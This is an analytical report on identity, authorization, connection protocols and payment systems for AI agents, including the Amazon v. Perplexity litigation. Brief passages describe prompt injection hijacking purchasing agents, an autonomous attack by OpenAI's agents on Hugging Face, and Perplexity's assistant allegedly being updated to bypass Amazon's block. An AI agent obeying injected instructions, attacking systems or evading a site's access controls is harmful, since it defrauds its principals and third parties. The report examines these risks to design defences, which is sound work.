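NIST wants to give firms a working example to copy. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) demonstrate agent identity using products already on the market. A practice guide would then detail each example. They also asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

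More than 600 formal responses followed, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for 10 November. By then NIST had completed some related work. In September, it finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). On 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the blog series that began with *Back to the Future*. But the post is not binding, and Galluzzo's description still calls the demonstration project "planned". In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

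The slow pace matters less for large companies, which can hire specialists to combine the existing standards. Smaller firms would benefit more from an example they could copy. But the project will at first cover only agents inside organisations. Booth and colleagues leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so the guide may help the office-supply firm manage its own agent without helping the shop judge a stranger's agent.

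The standards are also at very different stages. OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE are available now. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) builds on such standards so that software can prove its identity across different systems, and NIST describes it as still emerging. Work on tracing who delegated what to whom is at an even earlier stage. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. OAuth and WIMSE both have working groups there, while delegation and traceability for agents had a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the organisation uses to explore a topic before deciding whether to set up a group.

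### Chains, copies and customers' agents

Existing standards work best when one agent acts for one principal within one organisation, and are harder to apply when several agents form a chain. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST that identity becomes unclear when agents create sub-agents, and that agents often lack an identifier that other organisations can look up. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, advises firms that depend on deep chains of agents to "expect to pioneer".

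The difficulty is mostly trust between organisations. Suppose the supplies agent asks a comparison company's agent for prices, and that agent asks a wholesaler's agent about stock. Each company has its own authorisation server, so the wholesaler has to decide whether to trust tokens that the other two issued. A token from an OAuth exchange can list the earlier agents in the chain, but under the standard the wholesaler is supposed to treat that list only as information and base its decision on the agent making the request and the party it acts for.

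Valid credentials also cannot show that a chain of agents is still doing what the principal wanted. In Chan's example, inventory agents read a malicious instruction on a supplier's website. Every agent could have a genuine identity and stay within its permissions while placing orders that benefit the attacker. Good identity records would help investigators afterwards, and narrow permissions would limit the loss, but neither would prevent the hijacking.

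Copying also complicates identity, because an agent, unlike a person, can run in a thousand places at once. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that operators can clone agents, split them into different versions or merge them, and that an identity system has to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Booth and colleagues ask whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task.

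A firm could reasonably give an agent a lasting name for its role, such as "supplies agent", a version number for its model and instructions, and a separate number for each running copy. An investigator could then tell whether one copy misbehaved or the whole version was faulty. The firm's spending limit should apply to the role, since a monthly limit on each copy would let five copies spend five times as much. A good record under an old version is weak evidence about a new one, because a different model may make different mistakes.

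Customers' own agents are even harder for a shop to manage. If a shopper gives an agent a password and the agent uses an ordinary browser, the login looks the same as if the shopper had typed it. The shop might guess from the speed of the clicks, but it can't control how the customer set up the agent. NIST reports that FIDO and other standards bodies are looking at agent credentials linked to the user's identity, but that this work is at an early stage. Signed web requests let cooperative agents identify themselves to a website, but they don't expose agents whose users pass them off as people.

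### A registry that traces agents to people

Hadfield and colleagues propose to make agents traceable without making everyone show a name. Their design came out of a workshop in August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. It has four main parts:

1. An agent's principal registers it with a third-party registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier. Counterparties see the identifier, and the registry can connect it to a responsible legal person, which may be a company.
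2. The registry also holds an agent profile. This gives the underlying model and its evaluations, the provider, the principal, what the agent may do and who approved it.
3. Each counterparty decides how much to check. A shop selling paper might ignore identity altogether, a shop selling laptops might confirm that the agent has an identifier, and a bank might ask to see parts of the profile.
4. A neutral third party can keep the sensitive information in escrow and disclose it only through due process of law if the agent causes harm.

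Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the owner. The comparison is inexact because a licence plate shows everyone the same number, while they call the identifiers "pairwise". In existing login systems, that means each website sees a different identifier for the same user, so two shops cannot match their records. The difference matters because an identifier that an agent used everywhere could reveal a great deal about its principal, even without a name attached.

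Privacy is therefore a serious objection. Flanagan asks what identifying an agent means for the person behind it, and an agent that shops, books doctors' appointments and answers letters could leave a revealing trail. Hadfield and colleagues accept the danger, especially if registries store the data centrally. They reply that identity systems should collect little data and have clear rules on who may use it and why. Escrow would also help. But if a registry is queried each time an agent meets a new counterparty, the queries could reveal where the agent goes, even if they don't show what it buys. The design would need to limit records of those queries too.

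Another objection is that registries could become gatekeepers. If banks and shops refused unregistered agents, a registry could shut a business out by rejecting or suspending its agent. Hadfield and colleagues say the system needs no new government body or legislation and could begin with voluntary adoption of existing and proposed standards. This makes a single state-run gatekeeper less likely, but a dominant private registry could have similar power. Competition between registries would reduce that power, but a registry might then attract customers by checking them carelessly. Counterparties would have to decide which registries to trust.

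Identity checks could also add friction, including for people, who may have to prove that they are not agents. Hadfield and colleagues answer that checks should be optional and grow stricter with the risk, as a person needs identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. This works well for honest users, but criminals and agents running without a human principal have no reason to register. The registry would restrain them only if counterparties required an identifier for consequential actions, and the system would then no longer be optional for those actions.

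A valid identifier may still lead investigators to a shell company without money, or to someone whose credentials a criminal has stolen. So the registry would make it easier to find a responsible party without ensuring that the party can pay. Investigators can also sometimes trace an agent without a registry. Hadfield and colleagues themselves cite an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously and that was eventually traceable to OpenAI. They worry about future cases in which someone covers their tracks, but a registry would help least against such people unless services refused to deal with unregistered agents.

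Tiered checks for a few risky activities, such as opening bank accounts or renting large amounts of computing power, therefore look more promising than a registry for every agent. The services involved already identify their customers, so the checks would add little friction. A general registry would need much wider cooperation. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, even the US government does not yet have a unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents.

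### Is missing identity holding agents back?

The supplies agent may pass the four-question test on ability and demand, but a lack of separate identities does not generally prevent deployment, because there is an easy workaround: people already give agents passwords. NIST's complaint is that this works well enough to have become common. Its post contains no evidence that use jumps when firms give agents identities of their own.

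There are probably exceptions. A bank that must be able to prove who authorised a transfer, or a hospital that must control who sees patients' records, may have no acceptable workaround. A large company's security department might refuse to let in any agent without its own identity. Without an identity system, such organisations might not be able to use agents at all.

For oversight, however, an agent's own identity is close to necessary for tracing responsibility across organisations. Suppose the firm needs to show that the supplies agent, rather than the office manager, ordered the toner. If both used the same login, the shop's records cannot show which of them placed the order. The firm could compare the time of the order with the agent's own records, but the shop would have to trust the firm's account, and the firm has money at stake in the dispute. A separate identity also helps only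 if somebody keeps the records.

The firm has some reason to give its agent a separate identity, since that makes the agent easier to limit and switch off. But the firm has to do the work of setting it up, while much of the benefit goes to the shop and to anyone else the agent might harm. NIST concludes that for consumers the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path", or people will go on sharing passwords. The same is probably true of small firms, so whether they use separate identities depends heavily on whether the companies that sell agents make that the default.

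## Connecting an agent to tools and getting websites to admit it

Besides an identity and a token, the supplies agent needs a way to order from the shop. It can use the shop's website as a person would, which requires no help from the shop. It can also send the order to the shop's software through a protocol, an agreed format for messages between programs. This works only if the shop, or a company acting for it, has built something for the agent to connect to.

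### Operating a website as a person would

Developers use the term "computer use" for agents that operate websites through the screen. The agent's software takes a screenshot, a model chooses the next click or keystroke, and the software carries it out and takes another screenshot. Comet, a browser the AI company Perplexity released in 2025, has an assistant that works this way. Judge Smith (2026) explains in the appeals court opinion *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the page.

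Computer use is slow, because every step needs a new screenshot and a new decision, and it can fail when a shop redesigns its pages. It also exposes the agent to everything on the page, including malicious instructions. Its great advantage is that it works on most websites without anyone's agreement. But if the supplies agent types 120 into the quantity box, the page treats the number as if a person had typed it.

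### One tool call and one handover

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a standard way to use tools and data. A shop that supports it runs a server that lists the available tools, each with a name, a description and a schema specifying the information the tool needs. The model picks a tool and fills in that information, and the agent's software sends it to the server as a tool call.

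Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, is used when the other side is also an agent. Suppose the supplies agent needs a quote from a wholesaler's agent. It first reads that agent's Agent Card, a description of what the agent can do and how to log in, then sends its request. The wholesaler's agent can open a task, which may take seconds or days, and report on its progress until the quote is ready. The table shows what the main messages contain, with illustrative details.

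| Message | What it carries | In the supplies example |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool call | A request number, the tool's name and the details it needs | "Create order": toner, quantity 12 |
| MCP result | The same request number, the output and a flag if the tool failed | An order number and a total of $480 |
| A2A Agent Card | The agent's name, web address, skills and login methods | The wholesaler's agent gives quotes and accepts OAuth tokens |
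| A2A message | A message number, the sender's role and text, files or data | A request for a price on 12 cartridges |
| A2A task | A task number, its status and any finished output | "Input required" until the firm names its printer, then "completed", with the quote |

When these messages travel over the web, the agent's access token normally goes in the request header rather than in the message itself.

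Neither format checks whether an order is sensible. A tool call for 120 cartridges is as valid as one for 12 unless the schema sets a maximum quantity, and a shop has little reason to set one that suits this firm. A2A also lets each agent keep its inner workings private, which protects the wholesaler's trade secrets but prevents the firm from seeing how the wholesaler's agent arrived at its price.

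Both protocols now belong to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Google handed over A2A in June 2025. Anthropic handed over MCP that December, placing it in the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. At the time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. Downloads exaggerate use, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. A2A started with the backing of more than 50 companies, but that is weaker evidence of use, because endorsing a protocol takes much less effort than running it.

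MCP versions are named by date. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite the revision of 28 July 2026 and judge that the protocols for agent communication are maturing quickly.

### Telling a welcome agent from an unwanted bot

A shop that wants to admit some agents must first distinguish them from a lot of other automated traffic. According to Hadfield and colleagues, Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700 percent. The first figure includes search-engine crawlers, price scrapers and monitoring tools as well as agents. The second is hard to interpret because Hadfield and colleagues give neither a starting level nor a period. If agent traffic started from a very low level, it could still be a small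 share of the total.

The oldest way to sort these visitors is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the automated visitors it wants to keep out. In August 2025 Amazon updated its file to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. But bots can ignore the file. Sites also look at the user-agent string, a short text that names the browser or other program, but any program can send a false name. Sites can catch crude bots by their network addresses, but an agent in a customer's own browser has the same address as the customer.

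Web Bot Auth replaces the unverified name with a cryptographic signature. Engineers have been developing it at the Internet Engineering Task Force since 2025, and it works as follows:

1. The company that operates the agent creates a pair of linked keys and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and a label shows which public key to use.
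3. The site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site applies its own rules. It might let the agent read product pages but keep it out of customer accounts.

Someone who copies the signature cannot use it on another site and can use it only briefly on the same one. The method resembles the DPoP signatures that tie a token to its holder, but its purpose is to show which company operates the agent. It does not show who the agent is acting for or whether it will behave well. Sites can use a signature to block an agent as easily as to admit it, so operators have a reason to sign only if they expect sites to admit their agents.

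### When blocking agents pays

Many shops and publishers have sound commercial reasons to refuse agents until they know more about them. Suppose, for illustration, that a shop makes $4 profit on each order and another $1 from the advertisements a person sees while shopping. An agent's order earns the shop $4 if it is extra, meaning the shop would not otherwise have received it, but loses the shop $1 of advertising if the customer would have visited the site themselves. If a share *s* of agents' orders are extra, admitting agents is profitable only if 4*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, so more than 20 percent of the orders must be extra.

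The break-even share is *a*/(*m* + *a*), where *m* is the profit on an order and *a* is the lost advertising income. A wholesaler that carries no advertising gains from any extra order. A very large shop gains less, because most people who would send an agent there are probably customers already. For a publisher that relies on advertising, *m* is close to zero when an agent reads an article and passes on a summary, so admitting agents is almost never profitable. Consistent with this, the News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade body for news publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon when its dispute with Perplexity reached the appeals court.

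The calculation leaves out fraud, complaints and the cost of serving the extra traffic, all of which make blocking more attractive. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon argued that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before charging advertisers. Amazon also has its own products to protect, and PPC Land notes that it launched the shopping chatbot Rufus and tested "Buy For Me", a feature that buys from other companies' websites. In October 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon was talking to possible partners about outside agents. Blocking by default strengthens its position in such talks, because a shop that already admits every agent has little left to offer.

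### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet is the first major court test of whether a shop can keep out an agent sent by its own customer. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. According to PPC Land's report of the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got round it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed how its assistant identified itself.

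Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal claim requires Amazon to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the assistant, so the assistant's actions are Perplexity's. It called this a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

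Perplexity replied that its computers never accessed Amazon's, because the page goes to the user's browser first and screenshots go to Perplexity only afterward. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout.

In March 2026 the district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store while the case continued. It found strong evidence that the assistant entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused that order and then, on 4 August, cancelled it. Smith, writing for the court, held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company, and on the evidence so far Perplexity had not itself accessed Amazon's servers.

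Two precedents gave the court only limited help. In a 2016 case, Facebook beat Power Ventures, a company that kept triggering messages on the network after Facebook told it to stop, but the judges had only assumed that Power gained access. A later ruling cleared a browser extension that passively recorded what users saw, whereas Comet's assistant also acts. The court therefore relied on a rule that ambiguous criminal laws should be read narrowly. It warned that under Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might face criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

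The ruling concerned a temporary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It did not establish a general right to send agents to any website. Smith left open whether Perplexity might gain access if it controlled the assistant differently, and whether it could be liable under other laws. The outcome might therefore differ for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and loads the shop's pages from there. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

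The appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on the court's understanding of how Comet works. The case is now back in the district court, which has not yet decided it.

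### The shop's consent and the customer's choice

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Constantin also reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

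Perplexity responds that an agent belongs to its user. It argues that companies have no right to discriminate between customers based on the AI they choose, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports. In a statement quoted by Country News, Perplexity also said that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. For customers, skipping the advertisements may be a good reason to use an agent.

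Neither company's comparison fits well. Comet's assistant works inside an account the customer already holds, whereas a delivery app deals with restaurants as a business in its own right. Unlike Safari, the assistant can also decide which product to put in the basket.

Amazon's security argument is reasonable in principle, since an agent that reads a malicious page while logged in could do real damage. But the evidence Amazon gave the appeals court was weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. The court was also unconvinced that a worse shopping experience would make Amazon lose its customers' goodwill, partly because those customers had chosen to use the assistant.

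In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer sensibly proposes that the user's delegation should determine whose behalf an agent acts on, and the platform's permission should determine where it may act. He considers it essential that agents identify themselves, but prefers credentials that work across many sites to a separate system on each platform. This gives shops a strong claim to know that a visitor is an agent, but a weaker claim to choose which agent a customer may use, particularly when the shop offers a rival agent.

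In practice the two claims are hard to separate. The dispute was mainly about Perplexity's refusal to identify its assistant, and identifying it would have let Amazon block it. If shops turn away every agent that identifies itself, only agents that pass for people will get in, which is bad for oversight. Shops could encourage agents to identify themselves by giving those that do some access, even if it is slower or more limited than a person's.

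### Why permission is the scarcer complement

A lack of protocols doesn't keep shopping agents out. MCP and A2A are free to use, and Comet's assistant could shop on Amazon without Amazon supporting either. Protocols make agents faster and more reliable, which may determine whether a task is worth doing, but computer use is a tolerable workaround for many tasks.

Permission is harder to replace. An agent can sometimes get past a block, as Comet allegedly did within a day, but a firm can hardly rely on a purchasing method that the supplier forbids and may cut off at any time. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks whether the big platforms will ever agree on rules for agents and whether shoppers even want agents. If shoppers don't, permission will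 make little difference.

The two complements also overlap. A shop that opens an MCP server for orders has in effect decided to admit agents, and it can choose which tools to offer them. So a shop may lack a server because it is reluctant to admit agents rather than because the technology is missing, although a small shop may have nobody to set one up.

The office-supply firm has better options than the large platforms' dispute suggests. If one shop refuses agents, the firm can buy toner elsewhere, and a stationery wholesaler that wants regular orders has good reason to accept an agent. The firm should read the supplier's terms before connecting the agent, because the August ruling leaves shops free to enforce those terms against their own customers. The firm could therefore lose its account even if its agent breaks no computer-crime law.

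### What a connection proves about an agent

Even an agent that a shop has admitted may have proved very little about itself.

| What the other side receives | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A user-agent string | What the software calls itself | Whether the name is true |
| A Web Bot Auth signature | Which operator's key signed the request | Who the user is and what they authorised |
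| An MCP call with a valid token | That the token permits this use of the tool | Whether the principal wanted this order |
| An A2A Agent Card | What the operator says its agent can do | Whether it does it well, and whether it may commit the company to a price |

None of these establishes who is legally responsible for the agent. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted, whether someone validly granted that authority, or who owns the data it produced. Suppose a junior employee who lacks permission to open accounts connects the supplies agent to a new wholesaler. Even if every message were correct and every token valid, the wholesaler would not know whether the firm had agreed to anything.

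Blycha and colleagues propose to close this gap by registering each agent to an identified legal person and checking its actions against machine-readable legal terms as it works. They consider such infrastructure a precondition for any economy in which both people and autonomous machines take part. The gap alone does not support so broad a claim, since courts can assign responsibility afterward without a registry, though more slowly and with less certainty.

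How much of the gap a firm can close by itself depends on whom its agent deals with. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. The deploying organisation has less power over the controls at each stage. The office-supply firm can set any rule for its own agents, and it can agree in writing with a regular wholesaler which agent may order and up to what amount. If the agent can buy from any shop it finds online, the firm has no such agreement.

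## Letting an agent pay

The simplest way for the supplies agent to pay is to type in the company's card number, which the office manager has given it. This often works, but the card system was designed for human buyers.

Before approving an online payment, the issuer (the bank behind the card) may ask the cardholder for a fingerprint or a one-time code, which an agent acting alone can't supply. The issuer also estimates the risk of fraud from signs such as the buyer's device, location and past spending. An agent that runs in a data centre and checks out within seconds can look like a thief testing stolen cards. If the cardholder later disputes a charge, the issuer will want to know whether she made the purchase. The answer might be unclear if, for example, she asked an agent to buy toner but didn't ask for the 120 cartridges it ordered.

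Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, points out that existing payment systems offer little support for delegated authority, machine-readable consent, or evidence of what a user intended. *Inside agentic commerce*, by three Mastercard executives (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2026), likewise names intent, fraud prevention and accountability as problems the industry is still working on.

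### One purchase under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a detailed public attempt to fill these gaps. Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land, and donated the protocol to FIDO. The new version covers purchases an agent makes while the user is away. Google gives the example of buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale.

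AP2 works through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each mandate starts "open", as a set of limits, and the agent "closes" it by attaching it to a particular basket. Under the rules in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent could buy toner in the office manager's absence as follows:

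1. The office manager tells the agent to reorder toner when stock runs low. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her the limits. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, such as a wallet app. She approves with a fingerprint and the app signs the mandates, which name the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them.
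3. When stock runs low, the agent fills a basket. The shop signs a statement of the items, prices and total.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for exactly that basket and signs them with its private key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks one against the other and releases a payment token for this purchase only.
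6. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandates. The shop checks the basket against the office manager's limits and starts the payment, and its payment processor checks the payment mandates again.
7. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and may see a signal that an agent is involved. It can also demand further proof, in which case the office manager has to respond herself.
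8. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, whether or not the purchase succeeded.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which malicious text hijacks an agent. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker and require ordinary code to do the checking. The office manager's approval in step 2 is still a weak point, because the agent drafts the limits. If it writes 120 instead of 12, with a price limit to match, and she approves without reading, the mistaken order will pass every later check.

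A checkout mandate can list acceptable products and an exact quantity, while a payment mandate can set a maximum amount, approved shops, a total budget and how often the agent may buy. But version 0.2 contains inconsistencies. It defines the maximum amount in cents, yet its example shows 100.50, and the example for budgets appears to be in dollars. If the firm's software wrote the $500 limit as 50,000 cents and the wallet read it as $50,000, the $4,800 order would pass. The general rules also forbid an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the last attempt failed, although another rule is meant to allow repeat purchases.

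In a dispute, the shop can produce the checkout mandate and its receipt, and the payment companies can produce the payment mandate and its receipt. A digital fingerprint of the basket links the two mandates, so together these records show what the office manager approved and what the agent bought. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and also gave to FIDO, has a similar purpose. Kaushik says that AP2 defines how users give consent and that Verifiable Intent proves that consent to issuers, networks and shops. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the mandates and receipts, how a bank obtains the ones the shop holds, or who bears the loss. It also treats the user as an individual, so a signed mandate shows that the office manager approved the purchase but not that the firm had authorised her to do so.

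### Where the $500 limit is enforced

If the $500 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the model that mistook 12 for 120 may also overlook the limit, and the $4,800 order will then go through if the card has enough credit. If the issuer enforces the limit, it declines the payment whatever the agent does. The table also covers split orders and the wrong cartridge, the two mistakes that a per-order limit cannot catch. The figures are illustrative.

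| Where the limit is | 120 cartridges for $4,800 | Ten orders of 12, at $480 each | 12 cartridges for the wrong printer, $480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the agent's instructions | Goes through | All go through | Goes through |
| In the issuer's settings, $500 a purchase | Declined | All go through | Goes through |
| In AP2 mandates for 12 of the right cartridge, at most $500, once a month | Refused | Refused after the first | Refused |

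The firm can already set a limit through its card issuer without AP2. Many business card issuers offer virtual cards, extra card numbers with their own spending limits. The firm could give the agent a card limited to $500 a purchase and cancel it without affecting anyone else. But an issuer normally sees only the shop and the total, so it cannot tell whether the agent bought the right cartridges. AP2 makes it possible to check the product, provided the shop and the payment companies support it and keep count of repeat orders. Someone also has to list the acceptable products in advance, which is easy for toner but tedious for everything an office buys.

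A card limit offers no protection if the wholesaler delivers on account and invoices at the end of the month, because the cartridges arrive before anyone pays. The firm would have to enforce the limit when the agent places the order, for example through the agent's access token.

### Cards, chatbots and stablecoins

Visa and Mastercard announced agent payment schemes in April 2025, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. The network vets the company that provides the agent, then replaces the card number with a token for that agent to use. The cardholder proves their identity once and sets limits, and the network can tell the issuer that an agent is paying. The main advantage is that millions of shops already accept cards. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the networks also want to control who authorises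 agents, which would give them influence beyond their fees.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for checkout inside a chatbot. The chatbot sends the shop the customer's choices and receives a basket with prices, tax and delivery. Once the customer confirms, a payment provider issues a token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. The shop charges the token through its own payment system and can still refuse the order. Because the customer confirms each purchase, the protocol is closer to a new sales channel than to a purchasing agent.

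The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets software pay for things over the web without an account. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's early designers reserved but hardly anyone used. When an agent requests a page or data, the server returns that code with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer, usually in a stablecoin (a digital currency designed to hold the value of a dollar), and repeats the request. The server, or a company working for its operator, checks the signature and the funds, and the server then delivers the page or data.

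This suits very small purchases. At a common US rate of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, the card fee on a one-cent request for data would be about 30 times the price. The shop might like to save the $14.22 fee on a $480 toner order, but without a card the firm would give up its right to dispute the payment.

| Method | Who checks the agent | Who can refuse | Whether the buyer can get the money back | What the record contains |
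|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Shop and payment companies check its mandates | Any of them, or the issuer | Depends on the payment method | Signed limits, basket and receipts |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | The network, before it issues a token | Network, issuer or shop | Yes, if card dispute rules cover the problem | The card payment, marked as an agent's, and the user's limits |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | The shop chooses which chatbots to accept | Shop, payment provider or issuer | Usually as for any card payment | The order and the token's limits |
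| x402 | Usually nobody | The seller, or software that controls the buyer's wallet | Only if the seller sends it back | Addresses, amount and time on a public ledger |

AP2's mandates can accompany either a card payment or an x402 transfer, so AP2 does not really compete with the other methods. A mandate would give a stablecoin payment the evidence it lacks, but would not make the payment reversible.

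Mastercard argues that this is why agents will mostly use cards. On its July earnings call, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power Agentic Commerce*, executives pointed to identity checks, consumer protection and dispute rights, and said that stablecoins still need such protections. Digital Transactions' *Mastercard Focuses on Gains in Crypto And Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Michael Miebach, as expecting that "cards will prevail in an agentic world". Mastercard has a commercial interest in that outcome, but the argument is sound for a $480 order from an unfamiliar shop. It is much weaker for one-cent purchases, which few people would dispute. In June, Mastercard and more than 30 partners launched Agent Pay for Machines, which handles fast, tiny payments across both cards and stablecoins, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*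 (2026) reports.

### When the wrong order has been paid for

Card networks let cardholders dispute a charge and recover the money through a chargeback. The usual grounds are fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that differ from what the buyer ordered. None fits the toner order well, because the agent ordered 120 cartridges and 120 arrived. The shop's returns policy may help the firm more than a chargeback would. But if a signed mandate had limited the order to 12 and the shop still accepted 120, the firm could show that the shop had skipped a check that AP2 requires.

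In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised debit card payments and electronic transfers. A consumer who reports a stolen debit card to the bank within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that, the maximum rises to $500, and it can go higher if the consumer ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days. But a payment counts as unauthorised only if someone without actual authority made it and the consumer got no benefit from it.

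Under the regulator's official commentary, if a consumer gives a card to a relative or co-worker who then spends more than agreed, the consumer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank that this person may no longer use it. By analogy, a shopper who gives an agent a debit card would pay for its errors. The shopper would also pay if the agent is only a tool and not a "person", as the rule requires, because the payment would then be the shopper's own.

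Hijacked agents are a harder case. Under the same commentary, a payment is unauthorised if a thief obtained the card through fraud or robbery. An attacker who plants instructions on a website steers an agent that the consumer willingly gave the card to, without ever obtaining the card, so a bank could plausibly argue either that the payment was authorised or that it wasn't.

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and this limit generally applies to business cards too. Use is unauthorised only if the user lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". An agent that the office manager set up and supplied with the card probably has at least apparent authority, so the firm can't count on this protection for the toner purchase.

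European law creates a different difficulty because it regulates how the customer approves a payment. Strong customer authentication requires two independent proofs, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments it also requires "dynamic linking", which AP2's glossary explains as tying the approval to details such as the amount and the payee. This is simple when a customer approves a finished basket, but harder with an open mandate, which may leave both the amount and the shop undecided.

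One possible solution is to treat the agent's purchases like a subscription, where the customer authenticates once and the shop triggers later payments. This is an imperfect fit because the agent acts for the customer rather than the shop. If a payment is unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Whether giving an agent one's banking login is gross negligence could easily be disputed. Businesses can agree to waive many of these protections, so the office-supply firm should check its contract with the bank.

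### How much agents buy

Agents still make very few purchases. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said on the company's 27 October earnings call that agent commerce would remain "very small" relative to its business over the next four quarters (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. It had nearly 50 live AI partners and expected to double that number within months, but the number of partners indicates readiness, not how many purchases agents make.

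Hobart-Williams also reports that in July Mastercard cited research estimating that "agent-mediated" purchases made up 0.4 percent of online transactions worldwide by number and 0.2 percent by value, which makes the average one worth about half as much as the average online purchase. The estimate is second-hand and depends on what counts as "agent-mediated". If the term includes purchases where an agent chose the product and a person paid, then agents made the payment in an even smaller share of transactions.

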